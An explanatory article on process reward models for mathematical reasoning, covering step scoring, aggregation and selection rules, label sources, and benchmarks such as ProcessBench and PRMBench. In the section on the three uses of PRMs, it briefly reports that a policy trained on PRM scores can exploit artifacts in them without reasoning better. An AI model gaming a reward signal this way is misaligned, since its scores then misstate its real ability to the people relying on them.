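# How process reward models for step-by-step reasoning are evaluated

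## What a process reward model scores, and how the scores are used

Language models do better on hard mathematics when they write out intermediate steps, but each step can introduce an error that makes the later steps wrong. Researchers therefore train verifiers, which are models that judge written solutions. A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier that scores each step. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score and is trained only on whether each example's final answer was right. The model that writes the solutions is called the policy model.

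Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained both process and outcome reward models at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same at OpenAI on the harder MATH dataset, with far more human labels. Many later papers take their definitions from these two.

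### One solution, scored both ways

In one of the problems that Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose the policy model writes the five steps below and multiplies out the bracket wrongly in the fourth. The scores are invented, but a good PRM should produce roughly this pattern.

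| Step | Text | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.98 |
| 2 | Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.97 |
| 3 | Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.97 |
| 4 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.08 |
| 5 | Therefore x = 7. | 0.15 |

An ORM takes in the same five lines and returns one number, say 0.30, with no indication of where the trouble lies.

In the notation of *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the score of a step is the probability that it contains no error, given the problem $p$ and all the steps so far:

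$$r_i = P(\text{step } i \text{ has no error} \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

An ORM and a PRM can share an architecture. The ORM of Lightman and colleagues makes a prediction at every token, and they keep only the last one. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues makes a prediction after every step. ORMs differ from PRMs in their training labels, because ORM training gives every step of a solution the same label, copied from the final answer, while PRM training gives each step its own.

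A generative PRM writes out its reasoning about a step and then gives a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes many designs in which the score is the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no". A prompted critic is a general language model that is asked to check a solution but has not been trained for that task.

Steps are defined by convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy model to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) split solutions at blank lines, so one step can hold several lines of algebra.

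### From step scores to a solution score

To compare whole solutions, a PRM's user has to turn a list of step scores into one number. The aggregation rule does this. For a solution with $K$ steps the four common rules are

$$R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{i=1}^{K} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{last}} = r_K$$

For the table above, they give 0.08, 0.01, 0.63 and 0.15. The mean, 0.63, is much higher than the others because the high scores of the three sound opening lines outweigh the low score of the line that ruins the solution.

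Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. This interpretation holds if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. They acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Five steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.77, while ten give 0.60. Using the minimum score avoids this compounding. Using only the last score discards the other scores, so it makes sense only if the last score already accounts for the whole solution, which depends on the training labels.

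### Selection rules

Let the policy model write $n$ solutions $S_1, \dots, S_n$ to a problem, with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and let $R(S_i)$ be the verifier's score for a whole solution. Best-of-n keeps the solution with the highest score:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\max_{S_i} R(S_i)$$

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, needs no verifier. It keeps the most frequent final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

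Weighted voting combines the two, so that each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a] \, R(S_i)$$

These rules can disagree on the same samples. Suppose that, of five solutions to the fraction problem, three end in 7, with scores of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10, and two end in 14, the right answer, with scores of 0.60 and 0.55. Majority voting returns 7 by three votes to two, and best-of-n also returns 7, because a wrong solution has the top score. Weighted voting returns 14, by 1.15 to 0.90, but with other scores it could be the one that fails. Both kinds of voting also need final answers that a program can match against each other, as Uesato and colleagues point out, so unlike best-of-n, they do not carry over to proofs or essays.

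Step-level beam search uses the scores while the solutions are still unfinished. The search holds a set $B_t$ of $b$ partial solutions. For each partial solution $h$ in the set, the policy model $\pi$ proposes $m$ possible next steps, the PRM scores all $b \times m$ extensions, and only the best $b$ survive:

$$B_{t+1} = \operatorname{top-}b \,\{\, h \circ s \;:\; h \in B_t,\; s \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p, h) \,\} \quad \text{ranked by } r(p, h, s)$$

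Here $h \circ s$ is the partial solution with the new step attached. The loop runs until the solutions it keeps reach a final answer. Uesato and colleagues used $b = 1$ to produce training examples for their policy model. They generated 96 candidates for each step and kept the best one, for up to 15 steps.

### Where the step labels come from

Labels for an ORM are easy to get because a program can compare the final answer with the answer key. Step labels are harder to get, and there are four main ways to get them.

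Human annotators can write the step labels. PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A step that met every condition except the last was neutral, and all other steps were negative. Annotators could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because the researchers did not want to tie them to one method. For most of the project, annotators stopped at the first negative step, so those solutions have no labels for later steps. The sample is also far from random, because the researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong final answers but that their current PRM rated highly. They reasoned that each of these must contain a step the PRM had misjudged.

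Monte Carlo labels replace the annotator with sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, start from a problem with a known answer and a written solution to it. They cut the solution off after step $i$ and hand the beginning to another language model, the completer, which finishes it $N$ times (eight in their training data). They then check each of the $N$ final answers against the known one. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them is right and 0 if none is. The soft label is the fraction that are right:

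$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{some } a_j = a^*], \qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Here $a^*$ is the known answer and $a_j$ is the answer of the $j$-th completion. Repeating this for each step labels the whole solution without a human reader. In the fraction example, a completer that solves "5x = 6x − 7" as written will always get the wrong answer, 7, so step 4's soft and hard labels are both 0. If one completion in eight corrects the bracket, the soft label rises to 0.125 and the hard label becomes 1.

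A language model can also label steps when prompted to act as a judge. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, check each step in about 860,000 solutions. They then kept only the solutions on which the model and Monte Carlo labels put the error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data. Judges and annotators both need a rubric, and some rubrics give a correct step a bad label if it is hard to check. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects besides mathematics, sorts steps into GOOD, OK and BAD, and labels a correct step BAD if verifying it would take extensive effort. The PRM800K instructions have a similar clause.

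The last source is the outcome alone. The crudest version copies the final-answer label to every step, as in ORM training. A subtler one, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out in their survey, trains a model on right and wrong whole solutions and then reads step scores off the change in its probabilities:

$$r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid p, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid p, s_{<i})}$$

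In this formula, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before that training, $\pi_\theta$ is the model after it, and $\beta$ is a constant. A step scores well if the training made it more likely, although nobody has judged the step itself.

Formal tools can also label steps when the reasoning is formal enough. Zheng and colleagues cite work that takes exact step labels from the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle.

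### A correct step and a promising step

These sources do not all measure the same quantity. A human annotator or a judge is mostly answering the question "is this step correct?" Monte Carlo sampling answers a different one, "how likely is a right answer from here?", which in symbols is

$$V_i = P(\text{final answer right} \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_i, \text{completer})$$

Zhang and colleagues use "PRM" only for models that score whether a step is correct, and call a model that estimates $V_i$ a value model. Most of the literature uses "PRM" for both. A step's correctness depends only on the step and what comes before it, but $V_i$ also depends on which model finishes the solution. Using a stronger model to finish it can therefore change a step's label even if the steps so far are unchanged.

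A wrong step can still have a high chance of leading to the right answer. Wang and colleagues include an example, though they don't remark on it, in a solution they present as the correct one. The problem gives an arithmetic sequence with first term 18, in which the first six terms have the same sum as the first seven, and asks for the 13th term. Step 2 of the solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the common difference. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 is 15. This error need not affect the answer, because the two sums differ only by the seventh term, 18 + 6d, which must be zero whatever the first six terms add up to. So d = −3 and the 13th term is −18, as the solution concludes. Wang and colleagues' PRM, trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored the step at 0.85, which is reasonable as a forecast of whether the final answer will be right but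 wrong as a judgment of whether the step is correct.

Conversely, a step can be correct even though the policy model rarely reaches the right answer from it. Lightman and colleagues show a solution to the problem of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their policy model solved in 0.1% of attempts. The solution begins by noting that 100° is not a special angle, so the work will need trigonometric identities. This is true but hardly improves the odds of solving the problem, because the difficulty is in picking the right identities. If a completer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding from there, all eight of its attempts will fail more than 99% of the time, and the correct step will get a Monte Carlo label of 0.

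The rates of both errors follow from the definition of the hard label. If the completer reaches the right answer from a given step with probability $v$, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - (1 - v)^N$, where $N$ is the number of completions. With eight completions, a wrong step from which the completer recovers a quarter of the time gets a hard label of 1 about 90% of the time.

The choice of aggregation rule also depends on this distinction. Zhang and colleagues argue that the minimum and the product suit scores that estimate correctness, but not scores that estimate $V_i$. On a problem that the policy model solves half the time, a flawless solution might have $V_i$ scores near 0.5 for most of its length because the outcome is still uncertain. The product of five such scores is about 0.03. The last score is the natural choice for estimates of $V_i$ because it takes the whole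 solution into account. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used the minimum with this kind of score. Lightman and colleagues had earlier tried the minimum as an alternative to the product, but with correctness labels.

Human labels can also mix a step's correctness with its prospects of leading to the right solution. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to look for the first "major mistake", defined as a step that states something incorrect or that puts the right solution out of reach unless it is undone. Under the *VersaPRM* rubric, by contrast, a logical step can count as GOOD even if its direction turns out to be wrong. Outside mathematics, whether a step is correct may have no clear answer. For agents, which act in an environment such as a website, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and that one has to estimate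 it from the eventual outcome.

### Three uses, three tests

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished solutions, by best-of-n or weighted voting. Evaluations measure how often the chosen answer is right. The main baseline is majority voting over the same samples, because it needs no reward model.

Search uses the scores to choose which partial solutions to extend. A PRM that ranks finished solutions well may still rank their early steps badly, and a beam search cannot recover a good partial solution after dropping it. A PRM's performance in search therefore needs to be measured separately, as the accuracy reached with a given amount of computation.

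The third use is training the policy model by reinforcement learning, with the step scores as rewards. Wang and colleagues gave a reward at the end of each step, then tested the trained policy without a verifier to pick among its answers. Unlike the other uses, training lets the policy adapt to the PRM's faults. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic artifacts in them without reasoning any better. A test on a fixed set of solutions written before that training may not reveal such artifacts.

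Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reward model with metrics that match its intended use. A more direct test, which involves none of the three uses, is to check whether the PRM's scores identify the first wrong step in a solution.

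## Locating the first wrong step

Tests of PRMs usually stop at the first wrong step in a solution, because it is hard to say whether the steps after it are correct. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution that calculates x = 2 where the right value is 3. The later lines may follow correctly from x = 2 but be false for the original problem, so annotators could disagree about whether to mark them correct. The first error raises no such dispute, since every step before it is correct.

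This task is first-error location. Given a problem and a solution with steps $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}$, the verifier outputs one index:

$$\hat{\imath} \in \{-1, 0, 1, \dots, n-1\}$$

The value −1 means that every step is correct. Any other value is the position of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0.

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, began its solution like this:

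| Index | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°. |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. |
| 2 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°). |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. |

The label is 2 because that step misstates cos(180° − θ), which equals −cos θ. The next step is a true statement about cosine, but the earlier error still leads to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

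Researchers who need a label for every step have to choose a convention for labeling the steps after the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels them all as wrong, but acknowledges that this may not match how reasoning actually works. Zhang and colleagues instead deleted these steps from their Monte Carlo training data.

The first false step may also have no effect on the final answer. In the arithmetic-sequence solution described earlier, the wrong sum is the first error even though the final answer is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which applies the task to physics, explicitly requires annotators to record the first false claim rather than the step most responsible for the final answer. Applying conservation of energy incorrectly counts as an error even in an exploratory attempt, but applying it correctly and then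 dropping the approach does not.

### The construction of ProcessBench

Several earlier datasets posed the same task. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025), Tyen and colleagues (BIG-Bench Mistake) and Zeng and colleagues (MR-GSM8K) showed that even the best language models of the time had trouble finding the first error. The PRM800K labels could also serve as a test, but the second-phase solutions all end at the first error, and Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in the first-phase test set. MathCheck-GSM has 516 cases with synthetic errors in grade-school problems.

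ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, and any errors in them are real errors made by language models. The problems come from the test sets of four public datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, while MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain competition and olympiad problems. Twelve open Qwen and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The weaker models wrote none of the solutions in the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH subsets.

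These models divide their work into steps unevenly. Some put a blank line after every short phrase, and others pack several deductions into one paragraph. To make the steps more consistent, Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones at logical boundaries. This altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer changed. They then drew 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for each of the other three datasets.

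The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. Unlike the PRM800K annotators, they could see a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues provided reference solutions because annotators who did not know how to solve a problem hesitated, which made them slower and less accurate. They told annotators to count mathematical mistakes, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing conditions or justifications as errors, and also let them use their own judgment.

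Three annotators labeled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth joined, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same index. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, along with the few (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but no error that annotators could find. In all, they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

| Subset | Flawed solutions | Clean solutions | Average steps, flawed | First three agree, flawed | First three agree, clean |
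|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Flawed solutions outnumber error-free ones because annotators found errors in many solutions with correct final answers. Annotators agree less as the problems get harder. They also agree much less on flawed solutions than on error-free ones, since they have to agree both that there is an error and on where it is.

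The agreement figures cover only the 3,400 solutions that were kept, and the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of those. Hardly any of the discarded solutions can have had unanimous labels, so the first three agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they read.

### The F1 score

ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \, A_{\text{flawed}} \, A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{clean}}}$$

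$A_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier outputs exactly the labeled index, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the share of clean solutions for which it outputs −1.

Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On the Omni-MATH subset, it locates the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions and passes 86.3% of clean ones. Its F1 is 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 44.3. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on the Monte Carlo labels of the *Math-Shepherd* dataset. That PRM passes 95.0% of clean Omni-MATH solutions but locates only 4.0% of first errors, so its F1 is 7.7. An ordinary average of the two accuracies would be 49.5, which would hide how rarely the model locates the first error.

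A verifier that always outputs −1, meaning "no error", has an accuracy of 0% on solutions with errors and 100% on error-free solutions, which gives it an F1 of 0. A verifier that flags a step in every solution also has an F1 of 0, because it gets every error-free solution wrong.

The headline figure is usually the plain average of the F1 scores on the four subsets, which gives the 400 GSM8K cases the same weight as the 1,000 in each of the others. Some papers calculate it differently. In one experiment, *SCAN* (2025), a paper on cleaning Monte Carlo labels, computes a single F1 over all the samples pooled. The PRM800K-trained model averages 56.5 by the usual method and would score about 53.9 on the pooled samples, so scores in different papers can differ by two or three points just because of how the F1 is calculated.

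### From step scores to an index

A PRM's user needs a rule for turning its step scores into an index. The usual rule sets a threshold $\tau$ and picks the first step that scores below it:

$$\hat{\imath}(\tau) = \min \{\, t : r_t < \tau \,\}, \qquad \text{or } -1 \text{ if no step scores below } \tau$$

The five steps of the fraction problem had scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.08 and 0.15. Any threshold between 0.08 and 0.97 correctly identifies the fourth step as the first wrong one. A threshold of 0.05 flags no steps, and one of 0.975 wrongly flags the second step.

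Raising the threshold can only make the predicted error appear or move earlier, so accuracy on clean solutions falls or stays the same. Accuracy on flawed solutions tends to rise at first, as the PRM catches errors it used to miss, and then to fall as it starts flagging correct steps that come before the real error.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5, the natural choice for a PRM trained as a yes-or-no classifier. Other PRMs give scores on a scale with no natural midpoint. Zheng and colleagues tested two such PRMs, from the company Skywork, using the threshold that gave each its best F1 on the GSM8K subset. This slightly inflates their GSM8K scores, because the thresholds were tuned on the test data.

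Using the best threshold for easy problems could also make the other three scores too low, if it does not suit hard ones. To check this, Zheng and colleagues found the best threshold for each subset separately. On OlympiadBench, the larger Skywork model then passes 48.1% of clean solutions, up from 31.9%, but locates only 18.9% of first errors, up from 17.9%. Its F1 rises from 22.9 to 27.1. Since it scores 70.8 on GSM8K, the threshold explains only a small part of its decline on hard problems.

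Later papers tune their error detection differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) picks its thresholds on the MATH subset. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses GSM8K to pick both a threshold and a scoring rule for each model. One of its rules judges a step by the change in score since the previous step. This suits scores that estimate the chance of a correct final answer. On a hard problem that chance may be low from the start, so a sudden drop is better evidence of an error than a low value. Choosing a scoring rule as well as a threshold also adds another way to fit each model's results to the test data.

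A PRM's scores can also yield a probability for every possible position of the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the probability that the first error is at step $j$ as the chance that step $j$ is wrong times the chance that every earlier step is right:

$$P(\text{first error at } j) = (1 - r_j) \prod_{t<j} r_t$$

The probability of no error is the product of all the scores. Picking the most probable position for the first error can give a different result from using a threshold. Suppose a solution has four steps, each with a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 passes the solution, but by this formula the probability of no error is 0.13, while the probability that the first step is wrong is 0.40.

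### Scores since December 2024

The PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested when ProcessBench appeared in December 2024 had average F1 scores ranging from 26.6 to 56.5. The table lists some of them, followed by two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025 and one from Gadetsky and colleagues in 2026.

| PRM | Date | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
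| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 2024 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 2024 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 2024 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 2024 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 2024 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
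| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| uPRM (unsupervised) | 2026 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |

Most of the 2024 models do very badly on the two hardest subsets, as a comparison with blind guessing shows. Suppose a guesser flags a random step with probability $q$ and otherwise reports no error, and its random pick is right with probability $g$. Its two accuracies are $qg$ and $1 - q$, and the best F1 it can reach by choosing $q$ is $2g/(1+\sqrt{g})^2$. Flawed OlympiadBench solutions have 8.9 steps on average, so $g$ is roughly 0.11. The guesser can then reach an F1 of about 12.6 by flagging a step three quarters of the time, compared with 13.8 for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B.

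The PRM trained on human labels held up far better, although its labels covered only MATH problems. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weakness of the others to Monte Carlo labels, which depend on the model that completed the solutions and may be a poor guide to steps that other models wrote. Such labels also mark wrong steps as correct more often on hard problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training PRMs on different labels. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for about 860,000 solutions had an average F1 of 40.1. The PRM trained on a prompted language model's labels for the same solutions averaged 46.5, and the one trained on 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K averaged 56.5. The Monte Carlo PRM had the highest F1 of the three on GSM8K, at 74.0, but scored only 19.8 on Omni-MATH. The first two PRMs learned from the same solutions, so the gap between them must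 come from the labels. The human-labeled data contained different solutions, which may also have affected the third PRM's score.

Zhang and colleagues trained their released models only on solutions that passed their agreement filter. These models improved mostly on flawed solutions. On Omni-MATH, the 72-billion-parameter version locates the first error in 64.8% of flawed solutions, more than twice the rate of the PRM trained on PRM800K, but it passes only 78.8% of clean solutions, compared with 86.3% for the PRM800K model. The best prompted critic at ProcessBench's release, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 87.9, higher than any PRM in the table.

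Researchers training later PRMs have mostly tried to use cheaper labels. Gadetsky and colleagues used none. They took the solutions in PRM800K without their annotations and inserted a plus or minus sign after each step to represent a guess about where the first error is. They then measured the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model, assigned to those signs. The model scored about 13 solutions together so that each could serve as context for the next. The researchers then trained a PRM to favor the guesses that got high scores.

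The resulting PRM, uPRM, beat a baseline that used the same language model to score each solution separately. On Omni-MATH, for instance, its F1 was 39.8, against 26.6 for the baseline. It also located more of the first errors there than the PRM trained on PRM800K (34% against 29.8%), but its F1 was lower because it accepted only 48% of the error-free solutions. These two PRMs have different base models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the labels.

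Training on step labels from another subject can also help. *MedPRMBench* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a general model, on step labels for medical reasoning, and its average on ProcessBench rose from 10.8 to 55.3 without any mathematical step labels. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, but the paper's bootstrap analysis, which recomputes the scores on resampled test cases, found no clear difference between the two. A gap of about a point between PRMs is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

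The Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models were still hard to beat in September 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a PRM that scores 4.2 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH subset but lower overall, and attributes the latter's overall lead to its large-scale step supervision. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels in the same study had a very low F1.

### Near misses and early errors

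Exact matching gives no credit to a verifier that passes a flawed solution, or to one that rejects the solution but flags the step after the real error. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts the second failure as a separate kind of mistake. Giving a flawed solution a low score at any step may be enough for choosing among finished solutions, but a search that goes back to replace the bad step needs the right location.

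Whether a model places an error too early or too late may also depend on the type of error. Srivatsa and colleagues had prompted language models locate the errors in 1,002 wrong attempts at grade-school problems, then compared the predicted positions with the actual ones. When the error was a misreading of the question, the models tended to flag a much later step. When a variable was missing or unnecessary, they tended to flag a step slightly too early. Their predictions for calculation errors showed no tendency in either direction. PRMs may behave differently from these prompted models.

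Giving full credit for near misses would make the test too easy to pass by luck. In a six-step solution where the error is equally likely to be anywhere, a random guess hits the exact step 17% of the time and lands within one step 44% of the time. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for verifying advanced proofs, gives graded credit instead, with scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0. It also counts an error report as a match only if the report identifies the right step and describes substantially the same problem as the human reviewer did. ProcessBench scores only the step index, so a verifier can get full marks for flagging the right step for the wrong reason. Most PRMs could not be graded on their reasons, because they produce only scores.

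Errors also tend to come early. In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors fall in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 for OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark that covers several disciplines and includes images, has a similar peak in steps 0 to 3. A guesser that favors early steps can therefore do better than the random one above.

The early peak also means that few ProcessBench solutions require a PRM to check many correct steps before the first error. Only 9.1% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions and 7.5% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions have 15 steps or more. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence of how well a PRM handles much longer solutions, where it has many more chances to flag a correct step by mistake.

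### Uncertain labels and missing cases

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly for olympiad-level problems. Their figures for annotator agreement allow a rough estimate of the extent. Of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 26.6% needed all five annotators, which means that two of the five disagreed with the final label. In another 25.6%, one of four disagreed. An average annotator therefore matched the final label on about 83% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 94% of clean ones, equivalent to an F1 of about 88. The same calculation for GSM8K gives an F1 of about 94.

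These estimates overstate how well the annotators perform, because their own votes helped decide the labels and the most disputed solutions were removed. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 71.1 on Omni-MATH, well below the human figure, so label noise cannot explain most of its mistakes. If a verifier scored in the high 80s on Omni-MATH, it would be hard to tell whether a further gain came from better judgment or from a closer match to the annotators' habits.

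Removing disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable. But the discarded 30% probably include many of the subtlest errors and the hardest problems, as Zheng and colleagues concede, so scores on ProcessBench likely overstate how well a PRM would do on an unfiltered sample. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about audio, also filters, discarding a case if three human annotators all give different labels. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the lead author instead resolved disagreements without knowing who had proposed which label, which keeps hard cases but relies on one person's judgment.

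Training data could also overlap with the test data, since the problems in ProcessBench come from public datasets that include reference solutions. When Zheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, they removed every sample whose problem also appears in ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues also removed PRM800K samples that overlapped with the test data. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its results on PRMBench, another step-level benchmark, because PRMBench was built from PRM800K. These precautions cover the step-labeled data, but the underlying language model may already have been trained on the problems and their solutions. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of ProcessBench for contamination or wrong labels.

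Some of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's lead may also come from being trained on Qwen-style solutions, an advantage that removing duplicate problems would not affect. The same team at Alibaba made the PRM and ProcessBench, and Qwen models wrote 2,334 of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions. Qwen models also wrote the solutions in the PRM's training data, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both set the step boundaries in ProcessBench and checked the steps in the training data.

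## Benchmarks with finer labels, harder problems and other kinds of reasoning

ProcessBench scores do not show how well a PRM judges the steps after the first error or which kinds of error it misses. Some newer benchmarks label every step, which gives many judgments per solution instead of one. Others use harder problems or tasks outside mathematics.

### Nine kinds of inserted error

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* by prompting GPT-4o, a general language model, to rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a specified kind of error. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. An average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first error comes at about the eighth step, later than in most ProcessBench solutions.

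The cases fall into nine classes under three headings. Simplicity covers unnecessary steps, and soundness covers false ones. Sensitivity covers missing conditions, subtle traps and valid alternative solutions. The examples below are invented, mostly for the fraction problem, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The last two columns give scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM in the study, and for people.

| Heading | Class | Example | PRM | People |
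|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | "2/5 is 0.4 as a decimal," which the solution never uses | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Dividing an equation by 5, then multiplying it by 5 again | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | "2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7" | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Using 3x + 7 after defining the denominator as 3x − 7 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
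| Soundness | Domain consistency | "The fractions are equal, so the numerators are equal," a rule that needs equal denominators | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | "Beyond any doubt, x = 7" | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | "x² = 14x, so x = 14," which overlooks x = 0 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | Writing "7 less than 3 times x" as 3(x − 7) | 71.2 | 82.1 |
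| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | A correct solution that starts from a numerator of 2k and a denominator of 5k | 99.4 | 96.2 |

The multi-solution cases contain no errors, so a PRM can do well on them by accepting every step. The simplicity scores also need careful interpretation, because a redundant step is still correct and a PRM trained only to judge correctness should accept it.

The scores combine two F1 values:

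$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 F_1^{\text{neg}} + w_2 F_1$$

Here $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for finding correct steps, and $F_1^{\text{neg}}$ is the same for wrong steps. ProcessBench F1 is calculated from accuracies instead, so the two scales are not comparable. Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, and weights of one half nearly reproduce their published figures. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a general language model, accepted 89.0% of correct steps and flagged 49.8% of wrong ones. About 157 of every 1,000 steps are wrong. The model would flag 78 of these and 93 correct steps, for an $F_1^{\text{neg}}$ of about 0.48. It would accept 750 correct steps and 79 wrong ones, for an $F_1$ of about 0.90. The average of the two is about 0.69, and the reported score is 68.8 out of 100.

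By the same arithmetic, a verifier that accepts every step scores about 46. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored 47.0.

Gemini had the highest model score in the study, 68.8, although o1-mini matched it on a smaller sample. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2, and people scored 83.8. The human score comes from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent, who judged 50 cases per class. Each volunteer judged three of the nine classes, so the human score for any one class is a single person's result.

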